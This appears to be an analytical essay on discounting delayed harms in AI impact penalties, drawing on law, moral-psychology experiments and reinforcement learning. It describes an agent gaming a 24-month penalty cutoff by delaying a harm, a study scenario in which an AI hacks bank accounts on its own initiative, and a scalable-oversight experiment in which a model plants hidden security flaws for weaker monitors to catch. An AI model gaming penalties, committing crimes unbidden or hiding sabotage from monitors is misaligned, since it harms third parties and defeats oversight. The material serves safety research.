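The main objection to a sharp cutoff is that effects just beyond it count for nothing. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven County Decision* (2025) describes how this could happen in environmental review. After the railroad ruling, an agency may leave out the climate effects of fuel that its project helps to deliver because other bodies regulate burning that fuel. But those bodies are often states, which NEPA does not cover, or the Environmental Protection Agency, whose regulatory decisions have historically been exempt. In many cases no NEPA review would cover the climate effects, even if they were the project's most important environmental consequence.

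Scholars have begun to apply the ruling to older disputes. In *After Cumulative Effects*, Paterson (2026) argues that the ruling would have narrowed the review of Keystone XL, a disputed oil pipeline proposal, if the Court had issued it ten years earlier.

A probability cutoff can have the same fault. Leggatt mentioned guidance that treats an effect as "likely" if its probability is at least 66%, although he thought this might be too strict and did not adopt it. In the river case, where each link holds nine times in ten, the closure has a probability of 65.6%. A 66% cutoff would exclude the closure entirely, but would count it in full if one link were slightly stronger.

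An agent can also exploit a cutoff. Suppose the designers count every harm that appears within 24 months at full weight and ignore everything later. Ordering the cheap solvent saves 60 units but closes the fishery after 23 months, and the penalty for that leaves the agent 40 units worse off. If the agent spends 5 units on sturdier drums that delay the leak by two months, the fishery closes after 25 months instead, the agent avoids the penalty, and it comes out 55 units ahead.

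A smooth discount avoids this sudden change. The table compares the cutoff with a discount factor of 0.8 for each year.

| When the fishery closes | Penalty with a cutoff at 24 months | Penalty with a yearly factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 months | 100 | 65 |
| 25 months | 0 | 63 |
| 5 years | 0 | 33 |
| 10 years | 0 | 11 |
| 20 years | 0 | 1 |

With the discount, the sturdier drums reduce the penalty by only about 2 units, so they are not worth their price. The agent loses money on the cheap solvent either way and buys the safer one.

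Defenders of a cutoff can reply that a smooth discount only spreads the problem over a longer period. If the agent could delay the leak until the fishery closed after five years by giving up 20 units, its penalty would fall to 33 units, leaving it 7 units ahead. Any rule that starts at full weight and ends near zero removes the same 100 units in total as the harm moves further into the future, and a discount just removes a few each month instead of all of them at one date.

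The discount still has an advantage when forecasts are uncertain. Near the cutoff date, a two-month error can change the penalty by 100 units under the cutoff, but by only 2 or 3 under the discount. But for a closure at 23 months, the penalty is still the full 100 units under the cutoff, while the discount reduces it by a third.

A designer could avoid both problems by limiting how far the agent has to search for effects but giving full weight to any it finds. The Board did something similar when it estimated the number of new oil wells even though the law did not require it to. Under this rule, if a forecast showed that the fishery would close, the loss would count as 100 units whether it came after 23 months or 25. The agent would then benefit from not looking, so the designer would have to specify a minimum search and have someone else check that the agent did it.

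## Whether people respond to distance or to what comes with it

Moore would call the purchasing agent less responsible for the closed fishery than for the solvent in the drain, because more events lie in between. Someone who thinks distance matters only as a sign of improbability would usually agree, because the closure was less likely. Everyday cases cannot separate the two explanations, because longer chains are almost always less certain. Researchers call this a confound, meaning that an effect of one factor can look like an effect of the other.

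Suppose readers of a story think each causal link has a 90% chance of holding, and they rate an actor's responsibility, out of 100, as the probability that the act leads to the harm. They will give the actor 90 for a harm one link away and 66 for a harm four links away. The ratings fall steeply with distance, although these readers consider only probability. To rule out probability as the explanation, an experimenter could strengthen the links in the longer chain until each has a 97.4% chance of holding, which gives the whole chain the same 90% chance as the single link. If the ratings were still lower for the longer chain, probability could not explain the difference.

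Adding links to a causal chain also usually makes the outcome harder for the actor to foresee. In stories about people, a new link is often a decision by someone else, who could have refused. More time also passes, which may give the actor a chance to step in. Poor foresight and other people's decisions should make readers more lenient, while a missed chance to step in could make them stricter.

Research on physical distance has the same difficulty. People might feel a stronger duty to help a nearby stranger than a distant one, but they also tend to learn about the nearby stranger more directly and to have better means of helping. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, separated such factors in five experiments and found that distance itself made no difference. They studied how physical distance affects the duty to help, which is only a parallel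 to how the length of a causal chain affects blame for harm.

### Weak links and foreseeable harms

Engelmann and Waldmann varied the length of a causal chain separately from the strength of its links, which is roughly what the calculation above requires. In the three experiments of *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, with 1,302 participants in total, causal proximity had small effects once they controlled for factors that had varied along with distance in earlier experiments. Knowing whether a causal link existed at all substantially changed people's judgments of whether the act was permissible and how responsible the actor was, and it mattered much more than proximity did.

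Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, identifies foreseeability as the link between causal distance and moral judgment. A causal chain can seem weaker than a direct relation between the same act and the same harm. This leads people to think the actor was less able to foresee the harm, and they therefore judge the actor more leniently.

If this account is right, the leniency should disappear when people are confident that each link will lead to the next. Carro and Lagnado, summarizing Engelmann and Waldmann's later work, report that the effect of proximity tends to disappear when people perceive the links as sufficiently strong. Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020), in *Time and Singular Causation*, point out that nobody can observe a causal link directly. Unless the experimenter supplies the strength of each link, readers of a short story have to guess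 it, and the length of the chain is one of the few clues they have.

All this favors the improbability view over Moore's, but the view needs adjusting because foreseeability depends on what the actor could know, which may differ from how likely the harm really was. If a forgotten pipe carries everything in the factory's drain straight to the fishery, the closure may be certain and still surprise the agent. On Engelmann's account, people would be lenient about that closure, but much less so if the agent had seen the plans of the pipe, even though the number of links is the same in both cases.

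In the longer version of the story of Adam and Ben, Veronica dies in a later fall. Cheung and colleagues found that this extra link also lowered ratings of how foreseeable the outcome was, and that this effect was about three times as large as the effect on causation (0.06 against 0.02). In the fourth study, where participants knew what each man intended, foreseeability was the only rating that the extra link still lowered significantly.

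Cheung and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. A man who means to kill someone must have foreseen that she might die, so readers who know his intention don't need to infer his foresight from the length of the chain. But foreseeability does not explain everything, because in the longer versions participants thought the outcome was about equally foreseeable to both men and still judged Ben more harshly.

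### Broken rules and intended harm

The order in which people act can influence judgments about who caused a result, even when nobody could have foreseen it. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) wrote a story about two coworkers, Alice and Zoe. Nobody at their company knows that its central computer sends an empty e-mail to a nonexistent address whenever two people are logged in at once. The researchers varied who logged in first, whether the result was good, bad or neutral, and whether Zoe broke a rule. Each of 1,283 participants read one of the 18 versions and answered that Alice, Zoe, both or neither caused the result, or that they were not sure.

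When both women logged in at nine o'clock, 81.5% of participants said that both caused the e-mail. When one of them logged in half an hour after the other, 39.5% said that both caused it, and 43.9% said that only the later woman did.

The later login also completed the pair, so the preference for it may not be an effect of time. After the first login an e-mail was possible, and after the second it was certain. Spellman's rule, that people credit the event that most changed the probability of the outcome, predicts the same preference without reference to the half hour. Reuter and colleagues interpret their result this way.

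They then added a company rule that Alice may log in only in the morning and Zoe only in the afternoon, so that one of them is always free to answer the phone. Zoe breaks the rule by logging in at nine, and Alice logs in at half past. In this version, 62.7% of participants named Zoe alone and 14.7% named Alice alone. With the same order of events and no rule, 47.7% had named Alice alone. The rule has nothing to do with the empty e-mail, yet adding it shifted participants' choices from Alice, who logged in second, to Zoe, who logged in first.

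Timing may still have had some influence. When Zoe broke the rule and the two women logged in together, 80.4% named Zoe alone, compared with 62.7% when she logged in first. Reuter and colleagues call this difference marginally significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Neither login causes the other, also, so the experiment tests how people choose between two contributors, not whether responsibility fades along a single causal chain. The question may have exaggerated the preference too, because a participant who thought Alice was slightly more of a cause could express that only by naming her alone.

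For a true chain, the effect of intention is more informative. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) kept the length of the chain fixed and varied what two men, Adam and Ben, intended. Adam told Ben either to kill or only to "rough up" Veronica, and Ben meant either to kill her or only to hurt her. She died from the attack in every version. The table gives average ratings out of 100 from 136 participants.

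| What Adam wanted | Adam as cause | Ben as cause | Blame for Adam | Blame for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veronica injured | 80 | 95 | 85 | 94 |
| Veronica dead | 89 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

Participants rated Adam 15 points below Ben as a cause when Adam wanted her only injured, but the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer significant when he wanted her dead. Adam was equally far from the death in both cases, so distance cannot explain most of the 15 points. In the larger fourth study of 2026, Adam's intention to kill again narrowed the gap but did not close it.

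People also seem to care how reliably a distant cause would have reached its result. On average, participants in that larger study gave a likelihood of 69 out of 100 that Adam would have found someone else if Ben had refused. Participants who thought this more likely blamed Adam more and considered him more of a cause. This is only a correlation, but it fits Woodward's argument that people take the stability of a cause into account.

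One result from the 2024 experiments seemed to bear on distance itself. The 99 participants rated Ben as significantly more of a cause than Adam when Veronica died in the attack (91 against 85), but not when she died in the later fall. Perhaps the order of the two men matters less when both are remote from the death. But when Cheung and colleagues repeated the experiment with more participants and two additional stories, the difference disappeared only in the original story. They suggest that the characters may explain this. In the original story Ben was a hired attacker who may have acted for money, while in the new ones he was a friend or acquaintance who went along without any clear reward, which could make him seem a worse person. The comparisons between stories were too small to settle the point.

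### Longer chains that add blame

In three studies of careless acts, Frenga and colleagues found it relatively easy to make a defendant seem more blameworthy by adding steps before the harm. They found it surprisingly hard to reproduce the original finding that people blame a defendant less when there are more steps. If distance itself reduced responsibility, adding steps should never increase it.

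Missed chances to prevent the harm would explain this. Suppose a mechanic leaves a wheel loose. In a short version, the wheel comes off as the customer drives away. In a longer version, the customer calls the next day to report a rattle, the mechanic tells her not to worry, and the wheel comes off a day later. The longer version has more links and takes more time, but the mechanic looks worse in it.

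This only works for links at which the actor could still have intervened. Once solvent is in the river, nobody can get it out, so dividing its journey downstream into more steps would give the purchasing agent no more chances to intervene. But the agent could have cancelled in the days between the order and the delivery. Counting links does not distinguish these two stretches, although only the days before delivery give a reason for more blame.

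People can also blame someone for a harm when other people's choices came in between. *Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?*, published online in April 2026, examines actions that people copy from one another. For example, someone might post a video of a dangerous stunt, a viewer might repeat it, and the viewer's friend might get hurt trying it too. In four experiments with 1,777 participants, people blamed the person who started such a sequence for the harm at the end, up to two degrees of separation away.

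Participants also blamed the initiator more when an action branched in several directions and its consequences were therefore more severe. They seem to have considered how much harm the action caused, not just how distant that harm was.

Under Hart and Honoré's doctrine, a later person's free and deliberate act can relieve an earlier person of responsibility, but here people still held the initiator responsible despite the imitators' choices. This counts against the idea that an intervening choice always relieves whoever started the chain. People who blame the initiator heavily can still blame the last person even more. Two degrees of separation is also not very far, so the finding doesn't rule out a gradual decline over longer distances.

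### When the user or the AI chooses the crime

Carro and Lagnado's experiments are the closest of this group to the case of an AI agent. In their story, a widely used AI system has hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, at a cost of millions of dollars. A user named Henry Brown had asked it to "generate money quickly" without mentioning banks or crime, and the system decided on the hacking by itself.

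Fifty participants rated the AI at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and Brown at 42. The ratings were 78 and 45 for blame, and 68 and 38 for foreseeability. The AI may have been rated higher because it acted last, but it was also the only one to break a rule and the only one that meant to take the money from the bank. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the responses referred to intention or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to a broken norm.

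A second study, with about 160 participants, separated some of these explanations. In one version, Brown again named only the goal, and participants rated the AI 80 as a cause and Brown 51. In another, he told the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at that bank, and the order reversed, with Brown at 82 and the AI at 62. The reversal was even clearer for blame, with Brown at 87 and the AI at 47. Brown was one step further from the losses than the AI in both versions, so his distance cannot explain why he was rated lower than the AI in one and higher in the other.

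The explanation is less clear, because dictating the crime changes two things at once. Brown now intends a theft, and the AI has less freedom in how to act. In a third version, the AI picked the goal as well as the means, after Brown merely mentioned that he hoped to pay for a political campaign. This gave the AI even more freedom but hardly changed the ratings, which were 78 for the AI and 48 for Brown.

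Carro and Lagnado then swapped the positions of the man and the machine and tested a new group of 160 participants. The table combines these results with those of the second study. Each number is the average rating of the man or the machine as a cause of the losses.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Rating | Who did the hacking | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get money by hacking the bank | Man | 82 | AI | 62 |
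| Get money by hacking the bank | AI | 56 | Man | 84 |
| Get money | Man | 51 | AI | 80 |
| Get money | AI | 27 | Man | 93 |

A man who orders the hacking scores 82, and an AI that gives the same order from the same position in the chain scores 56, so position cannot explain the 26-point difference. Whoever does the hacking scores higher when the instruction is only to get money, but the man scores higher in either role when the instruction specifies the crime.

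Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy explains this. A person who receives a criminal order can refuse it, whereas participants may have thought of the AI as a mechanism that carries out the user's instructions. The user would then keep his responsibility, because a mechanism is more reliable than an intermediary that makes its own decisions and so bears more of the responsibility itself. On this reading, the user's distance from the harm reduces his responsibility only to the extent that what lies between them is unreliable, as the improbability view holds. But the researchers did not measure how much control participants thought the user had, so this remains a hypothesis.

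In a fourth study, they added the company that developed the AI. Its contribution came before the system was on the market, so it was among the parties furthest from the losses. In the version where the user dictated the crime, the company had learned during testing that its system could suggest attacks on banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants gave the company a causal rating of 78, below the user's 86 but well above the AI's 54. They also thought the company was best placed to foresee the harm.

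In the other version, the company had skipped the necessary security tests, and the AI chose the crime while the user was out buying groceries. The company scored about 82 as a cause, the AI 73 and the user 38. The difference between the company and the AI was not significant, even though the AI had robbed the bank and the company had only neglected its tests some time earlier. As with Zoe's login, breaking a rule seems to have offset the company's distance from the crime.

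In the last study, Carro and Lagnado added a link without changing what anybody did. They described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, this cut the user's rating as a cause from 51 to 25, although he had typed the same request. Beebee's objection to Moore, that the number of events depends on how someone describes them, seems to apply to ordinary judgment too. But a rule that lowers the rating for each added link would not predict these results, because dividing the AI in two did not lower the user's rating when he dictated the crime (it was 82 before and 89 after).

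These results are limited because all five studies used the same bank robbery, with participants from Britain and the United States. In most versions, the AI's own act also led directly to the losses, and only the people and systems before or beside it varied. Something came between the AI's act and the losses only when the AI instructed the man, and that was another person's decision. In the river case, by contrast, several links follow the agent's order, and none of them is anyone's decision. More relevant evidence for those links comes from Engelmann and Waldmann's work on chain length and from the fall that Cheung and colleagues added to their story.

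### The effect that remains

Some preference for the nearer cause remains with the controls in place. Engelmann and Waldmann still found a small effect. In the 2026 experiments, participants still rated Ben above Adam even when Adam intended the death. When the two components of Carro and Lagnado's AI chose the crime by themselves, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause and the language model 69. Both were software and took part in the same theft, so this comes close to comparing position alone.

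It is not a perfect one, because the tool moved the money and the model only directed it. Similarly, Ben used force and Adam did not. People may hold whoever physically does a thing more responsible, which would set the last actor in a chain apart without making the tenth-to-last seem any less responsible than the second-to-last. A discount of 0.8 per link assumes that responsibility keeps declining along the chain. The purchasing agent is four links from the closure, but it is also the last one in its chain that could be said to act.

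A result from the work on Adam and Ben suggests that people may not count links at all. Cheung and colleagues asked participants to diagram the causes of Veronica's death with arrows. Sixty-six people drew a simple chain from Adam to Ben to the death. Another 32 also drew an arrow directly from Adam to the death, which puts him one link away from it. The researchers found no evidence that the two groups differed in how much they considered Adam a cause, although a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect.

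There is even less evidence about elapsed time. Reuter and colleagues used a delay of half an hour, and when they introduced it they also changed which login triggered the e-mail. We can infer little from this about the two years in the fishery case, let alone the decades in the case of the rusting canister.

Moore needs a decline that depends on the number of events, but the effects in these experiments are mostly small, depend heavily on the story and sometimes run in the opposite direction. He could answer that his theory is about causation itself and that people may be poor judges of it. But much of his support for the theory is the intuition that remote causes count for less, and the experiments suggest that this intuition is largely about something other than remoteness.

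The improbability view explains more, but it cannot explain why a rule about answering telephones should determine who people think caused an e-mail, or why a man and an AI who give the same order should receive scores 26 points apart.

### From blame to a penalty

If a designer used people's ratings to set the penalty, the agent's decision could depend on which question the researchers asked. A loss of 100 units would count as 62 if people rated the AI at 62, for instance. In the river case, suppose the factory's owner knows what the cheap solvent will do to the fishery and tells the agent to buy it. This resembles the version in which Brown dictates the crime, where the AI scored 62 as a cause and 47 for blame. The solvent saves 60 units, so obeying would leave the agent 2 units worse off if the penalty were weighted by the causation rating, but 13 units better off if it were weighted by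 the blame rating.

If the agent had picked the solvent itself, the corresponding ratings would be 80 and 74, and either would deter it. So a penalty based on blame would stop the agent from harming the fishery on its own initiative, but not when a malicious owner ordered it to. People may have good reason to blame the owner more in that case, but most designers would want the agent to refuse the order, and the owner's guilt is no reason to weaken its incentive to refuse.

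The ratings are not shares of the harm, either, since the ratings of the company, the AI and the user as causes add up to 193 in the version where the company had skipped its tests. They also change when another party is added to the story. The user scored 51 when there was no developer to consider and 38 when there was one, though the bank lost the same amount. If a penalty changed in the same way, an agent could receive a smaller one for a harm because a third party had been careless too.

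Judgments of causation can also reflect a sense of fairness that doesn't belong in a measure of impact. In one version of the story about Alice and Zoe, their logging in at the same time deleted important customer e-mails. Neither woman had broken a rule or could have known this would happen. In this version, 43.2% of participants said that neither woman caused the result, compared with 11.1% when the result was a harmless empty e-mail. Reuter and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to call someone the cause of a bad outcome that was just bad luck. That reluctance is fair to Alice and Zoe, but a company that wanted to protect its remaining e-mails would still need a record of what deleted the others.

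Part of the mismatch is that blame and penalties serve different purposes. After a bank robbery, people decide which of several candidates deserve blame, which Carro and Lagnado call the problem of cause selection. An agent choosing between two solvents compares its options before anything has happened. It needs to know how much worse the river and the fishery will be if it orders the cheap one, and that does not depend on who else might deserve blame.

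Designers still have reasons to pay attention to these experiments. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a company may have to answer in court for what ordinary people think its agent caused. A designer may also want an agent to act in ways that people find acceptable. In either case, the findings suggest considering what the agent could foresee, whether it broke a rule and whether it was free to do otherwise. These factors do little to excuse an agent that knows its order will close the fishery, however many links the chain has.

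## How a discount would be set

The experiments give designers little reason to adopt a distance discount. Some may still want one because they share Moore's view or because their agent's forecasts leave out much that could go wrong. They would have to choose how to measure distance, such as in causal links or years, and how steeply the penalty should fall as distance grows.

The table applies four possible discounts to two harms of 100 units each, both certain to follow from the agent's act. One is the closure of the fishery, four links and two years after the order. The other is the poisoning of a well by the buried canister, three links and thirty years after the burial.

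| Scale | Weight of the effect | Fishery | Well | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ for an effect n links away | 51 | 64 | Depends on how finely someone describes the chain |
| Time steps | γᵏ after k months, with γ = 0.99 | 79 | 3 | Depends on the length of a step |
| Probability | e⁻ʳᵗ after t years, with r = 0.02 | 96 | 55 | r is hard to estimate and differs between effects |
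| Fixed horizon | 1 for the first 5 years, then 0 | 100 | 0 | Drops suddenly at the horizon |

The choice of scale matters more here than the steepness of the discount. An agent that discounts by the number of causal links has more reason to protect the well than the fishery, but on every other scale it has more reason to protect the fishery.

### Counting links

At a factor of 0.8, the penalty for the closure falls from 51 units to 21 if the river chain is described as eight links instead of four. The designers could restore it to 51 by raising the factor to about 0.91.

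That works only if they describe every chain in the same detail. Suppose an engineer splits the well's three links into six and leaves the river's four unchanged. At a factor of 0.8, the well falls from 64 units to 33, below the fishery's 51, so the agent's priorities reverse. Uneven detail is likely, because a factory with sensors in its drain will probably record more steps there than in the soil around a canister.

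A chain's length can be measured by giving each link a length of −ln p, where p is the probability that the link holds, and adding up the lengths. A link with a 0.9 chance of holding has a length of 0.105, so the river chain has a length of 0.42. Splitting the links into smaller ones doesn't change this total.

But the natural way to convert this length back into a weight is to take e^(−0.42), or 0.66, which is the probability that the whole chain holds. A chain whose links are all certain has a length of zero, no matter how many links it has. The repair therefore replaces a discount for the number of links with a discount for improbability, and a follower of Moore would have to reject it.

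### Counting time steps

As the falling vase showed, the inaction rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues already discount for time. A permanent loss that begins k steps after the action has the combined weight of every step from k onward:

(1 − γ)(γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + …) = (1 − γ) · γᵏ / (1 − γ) = γᵏ

With γ = 0.99, a permanent loss counts for 0.90 of its size if it begins after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500.

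A temporary loss that lasts m steps has a weight of γᵏ(1 − γᵐ). If the fishery closed after 24 months and reopened a year later, the closure would count as 9 units instead of 79. Raising γ to 0.999 would raise the permanent closure to 98 units but reduce the one-year closure to about 1, because the average would cover a longer future and one year would be a smaller part of it. Moving γ closer to 1 to protect against late harms therefore weakens protection against temporary ones, unless designers also raise the overall weight of the penalty.

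The weight also depends on the length of a step:

| Length of a step | Steps in two years | Weight of the closure at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 24 | 0.79 |
| One day | 730 | 0.0007 |
| One hour | 17,520 | Practically zero |

With the same γ, an agent that made decisions every hour would ignore the fishery, while one that made them every month would give it substantial weight. To avoid this, designers can fix the discount per year and calculate γ from it. The hourly equivalent of 0.99 a month is about 0.999986. This is harder for a language-model agent because its steps vary in length. One may be a search that takes a second, and the next may be a week's wait for a supplier. Its designers would have to discount by elapsed time instead of by step.

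### Discount factors in the gridworld experiments

The early experiments on impact penalties offer little guidance on how steep the discount should be, because the researchers chose the discount factor γ for other reasons. Turner and colleagues varied γ in attainable utility preservation, where it determines how much the agent's auxiliary goals depend on distant rewards. They reported results for a task in which the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck.

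At low values of γ, the agent tended not to move at all. Suppose an auxiliary goal offers a single reward on a square some distance away. If γ is 0.5, one step toward that square doubles the value of the goal, so the penalty for the step is large. If γ is 0.996, the same step changes the value by only 0.4%.

Performance was best when γ was about 0.996 and declined as γ approached 1. Turner and colleagues attribute the decline to the agent needing more experience to learn the value of its auxiliary goals. The best value of γ therefore reflected how fast a small program could learn on a small board. Someone who copied 0.996 into the rollouts of a purchasing agent with daily steps would count the fishery's closure as 5 units.

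Krakovna and colleagues use a second discount factor, γᵣ, for how long it takes to reach a state. If γᵣ is 1, the agent incurs a penalty only for making states unreachable. If γᵣ is 0.99, it also incurs a penalty for making states slower to reach. The two values led to different behavior in the task with the vase on the conveyor belt. Under the inaction baseline, with relative reachability counting only losses, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt when γᵣ was 0.99 but not when it was 1. Taking the vase off is reversible, so when γᵣ was 1 it incurred no penalty that the agent could remove by putting the vase back.

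This second factor discounts the time needed to undo an effect, while the factor in the rollouts discounts the time before the effect appears. The comparison helps in choosing γᵣ, but not in deciding how much less a delayed harm should count.

### Hazard rates

A discount for time is easier to justify if it represents a hazard rate, which here is the chance per year that an outside event cancels the effect. If this rate is constant at r, the probability that no such event has happened after t years is e⁻ʳᵗ.

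In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney uses this formula to examine whether people can predictably improve the very distant future. He compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on preventing human extinction. After what he calls an exogenous nullifying event, it no longer matters whether the money helped humanity survive. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway, or another intelligent species might replace humanity if it had died out.

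Both kinds of nullifying event could affect the fishery. Whether or not the agent orders the solvent, a disease might kill the fish or a government program might restore the river. Tarsney assumes that such events are independent of the choice under study. A cleanup that happens only because the agent polluted the river is an effect of the order, so it belongs in the forecast instead of the hazard rate.

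Analysts in other fields use low rates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a 2% chance each year of changes so great that historical trends no longer apply. It also reports that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, uses 1.4% a year to account for risks such as catastrophe and political instability. At 2%, the fishery's closure would count as 96 units and the poisoned well as 55. At 1.4%, they would count as 97 and 66.

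A yearly discount factor of 0.8 is far steeper, equivalent to a hazard rate of 22%. To defend it as an allowance for uncertainty, a designer would have to believe that outside events cancel a fifth of the remaining effects every year.

But different effects need different rates. If there is a 20% chance that the fishery will close within two years for other reasons, the fishery's hazard rate is about 11% a year, and the solvent's effect counts as 80 units. Tarsney points out that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. A sealed store of poison could last nearly as long, and an agent that applied a general rate of 2% would take too little care over it.

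The rate is also hard to estimate over long periods. Tarsney is fairly confident that his rate is below 1% a year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10⁻²⁰. In the first of his two models, where humanity settles other stars, preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if the rate is below about 0.0135% a year. In parts of the range, dividing the rate by ten multiplies the expected value of preventing extinction by about ten thousand.

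This uncertainty matters much less for the fishery. At 1% a year the closure would count as 98 units, and at any lower rate closer to 100. Unlike the first two discounts, this one doesn't depend on step length or the number of links. But if the agent's forecast already includes the possible nullifying events, applying the discount would count them twice.

### Doubt about the rate

If designers are unsure of the hazard rate, averaging the possible rates gives the wrong answer. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) showed this for the interest rates economists use to convert future gains and losses into present values. He argued for averaging the discount factors instead, which are the weights that the possible rates give to an effect at a certain date.

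Suppose the hazard rate is either 1% or 5% a year, with equal odds. Over a century, a 1% rate reduces an effect's weight to 0.368 and a 5% rate reduces it to 0.007. The average of these weights is 0.187, the same as a constant rate of about 1.7% would give. The average rate of 3% would give a weight of only 0.05.

| Years until the effect | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate | Weight at a constant 3% |
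|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.48 | 2.4% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 1.7% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 1.1% | 0.0000003 |

The equivalent rate falls over time because the higher rate's contribution soon shrinks to almost nothing. Eventually only the lowest possible rate matters. Tarsney explains the same result in terms of evidence. A century without a nullifying event is a reason to think such events are rare. In this example, it would raise the probability that the true rate is 1% from 50% to 98%.

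Uncertainty about the discount rate makes little difference for the fishery, because the two weights are almost identical at two years. It raises the penalty for the well from 41 units to 48, and it can determine whether harms several centuries away count at all.

In reinforcement learning, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) similarly concludes that the usual constant discount factor for rewards is appropriate if the hazard rate is known exactly, but that uncertainty about the rate leads to other curves. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the weight after t years is hyperbolic, 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

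*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that such curves can make an agent reverse its choice as time passes. Suppose k is 0.25 and the agent can store waste in either steel or plastic drums. Steel drums will cause 60 units of harm in ten years, and plastic drums will cause 75 units in twelve. Today the discounted penalties are about 17 for steel and 19 for plastic, so the agent chooses steel. If it recalculates with the same curve ten years later, the penalties are 60 for steel and 50 for plastic, so it moves the waste into plastic.

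The reversal happens because restarting the curve ignores what the agent has learned. Ten years without a nullifying event should lower its estimate of k from 0.25 to about 0.07. The penalty for plastic is then 66 units, and the agent keeps the steel drums. Designers who adopt a falling rate should therefore have the agent update its beliefs about the hazard instead of restarting the curve at every decision.

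### A fixed horizon

A fixed horizon has the same fault as any sharp cutoff, but the drop is smaller if the designers also apply a smooth discount. If γ is 0.99 a month, a 100-unit effect still has a weight of 0.55 after five years, so a horizon there would remove 55 units at once. A horizon after 500 months, or about 42 years, would remove less than 1 unit. Tarsney's calculation also has a final date, but stopping it at any point after 100 million years would almost never change which option is better.

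Designers who need a horizon to limit computation can therefore place it where the smooth discount already gives the remaining effects little weight. A lower discount moves that point further away. At a hazard rate of 2% a year, effects keep more than 1% of their weight for 230 years, which is probably longer than any agent could simulate in useful detail.

Turner and colleagues found that the length of their rollouts made no difference, provided they were long enough for the relevant interactions to occur. Designers can easily tell how long that is in a test where an off-switch takes effect after two steps, but they would have to guess for a purchasing agent.

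### The agent's own discount

The discounts described so far are all part of the penalty. The agent's usual discount on future rewards also applies if the designers deduct the penalty when the fishery closes, but not if they deduct it when the agent places the order.

Suppose the agent discounts its rewards by a factor of 0.99 a month. The table shows how many units the certain loss of the fishery is worth to it at the time of the order.

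| Discount inside the penalty | Deducted at the order | Deducted at the closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 79 |
| 0.99 per month | 79 | 62 |
| 0.8 per link | 51 | 40 |

In the middle row, the designers discounted the same two years twice. The cheap solvent saves 60 units immediately, so a penalty of 62 barely deters the agent.

Krakovna and colleagues avoid this duplication by deducting the penalty at the time of the action. Their rollouts use the agent's own discount factor, so a delayed loss has the same weight as an equal loss of reward on the same date. This rule is coherent for an agent that discounts everything, but it assumes the reason for discounting the factory's savings also applies to the fishery's losses.

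A designer who wants to deduct the penalty when the fishery closes and still have it count in full could increase it to offset the agent's discount. A deduction of 127 units two years after the agent places the order counts as 100 units at the time of the order. The designer must know the agent's discount factor, and the agent must still be receiving rewards when the fishery closes.

Under the inaction baseline, the agent incurs the penalty at every step for as long as the world differs from the baseline. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 units per step for a permanent loss adds up to 100 times a single deduction, or about 7,900 units for the fishery. Designers who switch to this baseline may therefore have to divide β, the overall weight of the penalty, by 100.

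### Tuning the overall weight

Researchers have put more effort into choosing β than into choosing a discount. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each environment and kept the one that scored best. The score reflected what the designers really wanted, and the agent did not observe it. Designers can write such a score for a small board, but if they had one for the real world, they would hardly need a penalty.

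Another method is to start with a large β and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful values can be very narrow. If designers lower β in fixed steps, they might jump from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm.

Changing β cannot correct a bad discount either, because β multiplies every penalty equally. If a discount for links has reduced the fishery's loss to 51 units, raising β from 1 to 1.95 restores it to about 100. But it also nearly doubles the penalty for the solvent in the drain, which the discount had left at full weight.

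In Turner and colleagues' experiments, raising the overall penalty weight, λ, prevented the delayed effect but also kept the agent from completing some tasks. The agent without rollouts left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that weight, it also stopped reaching the goal in any task that ended when it got there, because the penalty for ending the task was larger than the reward.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action the agent could take. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe default. After each decision, the method updates the weight:

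λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the harm that resulted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the rate of harm the designers will accept. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a safe one, and the step size η controls how quickly it changes. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm ends up no higher than α. The proof assumes that the default never causes harm and that the overseers can tell every other action apart from it.

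Researchers tested the method on 300 real programming problems. A Claude model wrote three solutions to each problem, and for about half of them the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. A weaker model reviewed each solution ten times. When the method always chose the most thorough solution, 55% of its choices contained a planted flaw. With a target rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.0%, and with a target of 10% it was 9.7%.

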